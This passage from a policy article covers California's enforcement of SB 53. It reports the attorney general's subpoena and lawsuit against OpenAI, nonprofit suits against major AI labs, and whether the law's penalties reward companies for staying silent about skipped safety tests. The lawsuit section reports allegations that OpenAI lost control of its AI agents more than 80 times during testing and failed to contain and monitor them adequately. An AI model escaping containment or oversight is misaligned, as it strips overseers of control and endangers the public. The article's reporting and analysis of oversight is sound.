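After the February complaint, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office became much more active after the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. His department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (California Department of Justice (2026), in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The same week, Bonta said his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*).

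Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law as the legal grounds, but not SB 53. The suit could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs cite breaches of other laws. However, it is mainly about how OpenAI contained and monitored its models during testing, rather than what it left out of its cards.

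Some of the allegations do bear on disclosure. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that it had adequate safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, even an attorney general with a subpoena can struggle to get a full record of a company's tests. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

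Four days before the state's lawsuit, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The nonprofits want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). SB 53 gives them no way to seek penalties, and they are suing under the Unfair Competition Law.

As of early December 2026, no penalty for a missing assessment has become public, so companies still don't know whether a phrase like "where appropriate and practicable" would protect them in court.

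### Whether binding frameworks reward silence

Binding frameworks have exposed some gaps. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company had published its promises, and OpenAI admitted in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that it lacked a robust test of autonomy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may have encouraged that admission, although OpenAI's cards disclosed gaps before the law existed.

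Admitting a gap gives critics evidence against the company. Suppose a company skips a test that its framework promised, and the penalty is $1 million whether or not it admits this. If it discloses the gap, it pays $1 million when the state enforces the law. If it says nothing and has a 20% chance of being caught, it pays $200,000 on average. Even if a court counted the silence as a second violation with the same penalty, the average would rise only to $400,000.

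With those odds, admitting a gap costs a company less only if the penalty for an admitted gap is less than a fifth of the total penalty for a hidden one. The attorney general may be able to achieve this without a new law, because the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million. Admitting a gap also tends to bring the company bad publicity.

A company can avoid the choice by promising less. It can also put off building a test that might trigger an expensive rule. For example, a company could do this if its safeguards depended on a model's level of autonomy and it had no good way to measure that. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the company's old commitments, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a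 result.

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a detailed voluntary policy and a less demanding one for complying with the law. Both companies' most specific promises are in the voluntary policies, where they aren't subject to the law's penalties. One would expect this if the law rewarded vagueness, but the companies may have had other reasons. OpenAI points out that its older framework uses different definitions of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on the law's thresholds for computing power.

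The AI policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but doesn't want companies to write their own either. The proposed model is American financial reporting, in which an independent board of experts sets accounting standards under a federal regulator.

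Ball's argument is persuasive for the choice of tests, which may be out of date within months, but much weaker for a disclosure rule, which can stay the same while the tests change. California could require a developer to publish its rating of each new model for every risk its framework covers, or explain why it made none. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to add at least a line on loss of control to the Astra card.
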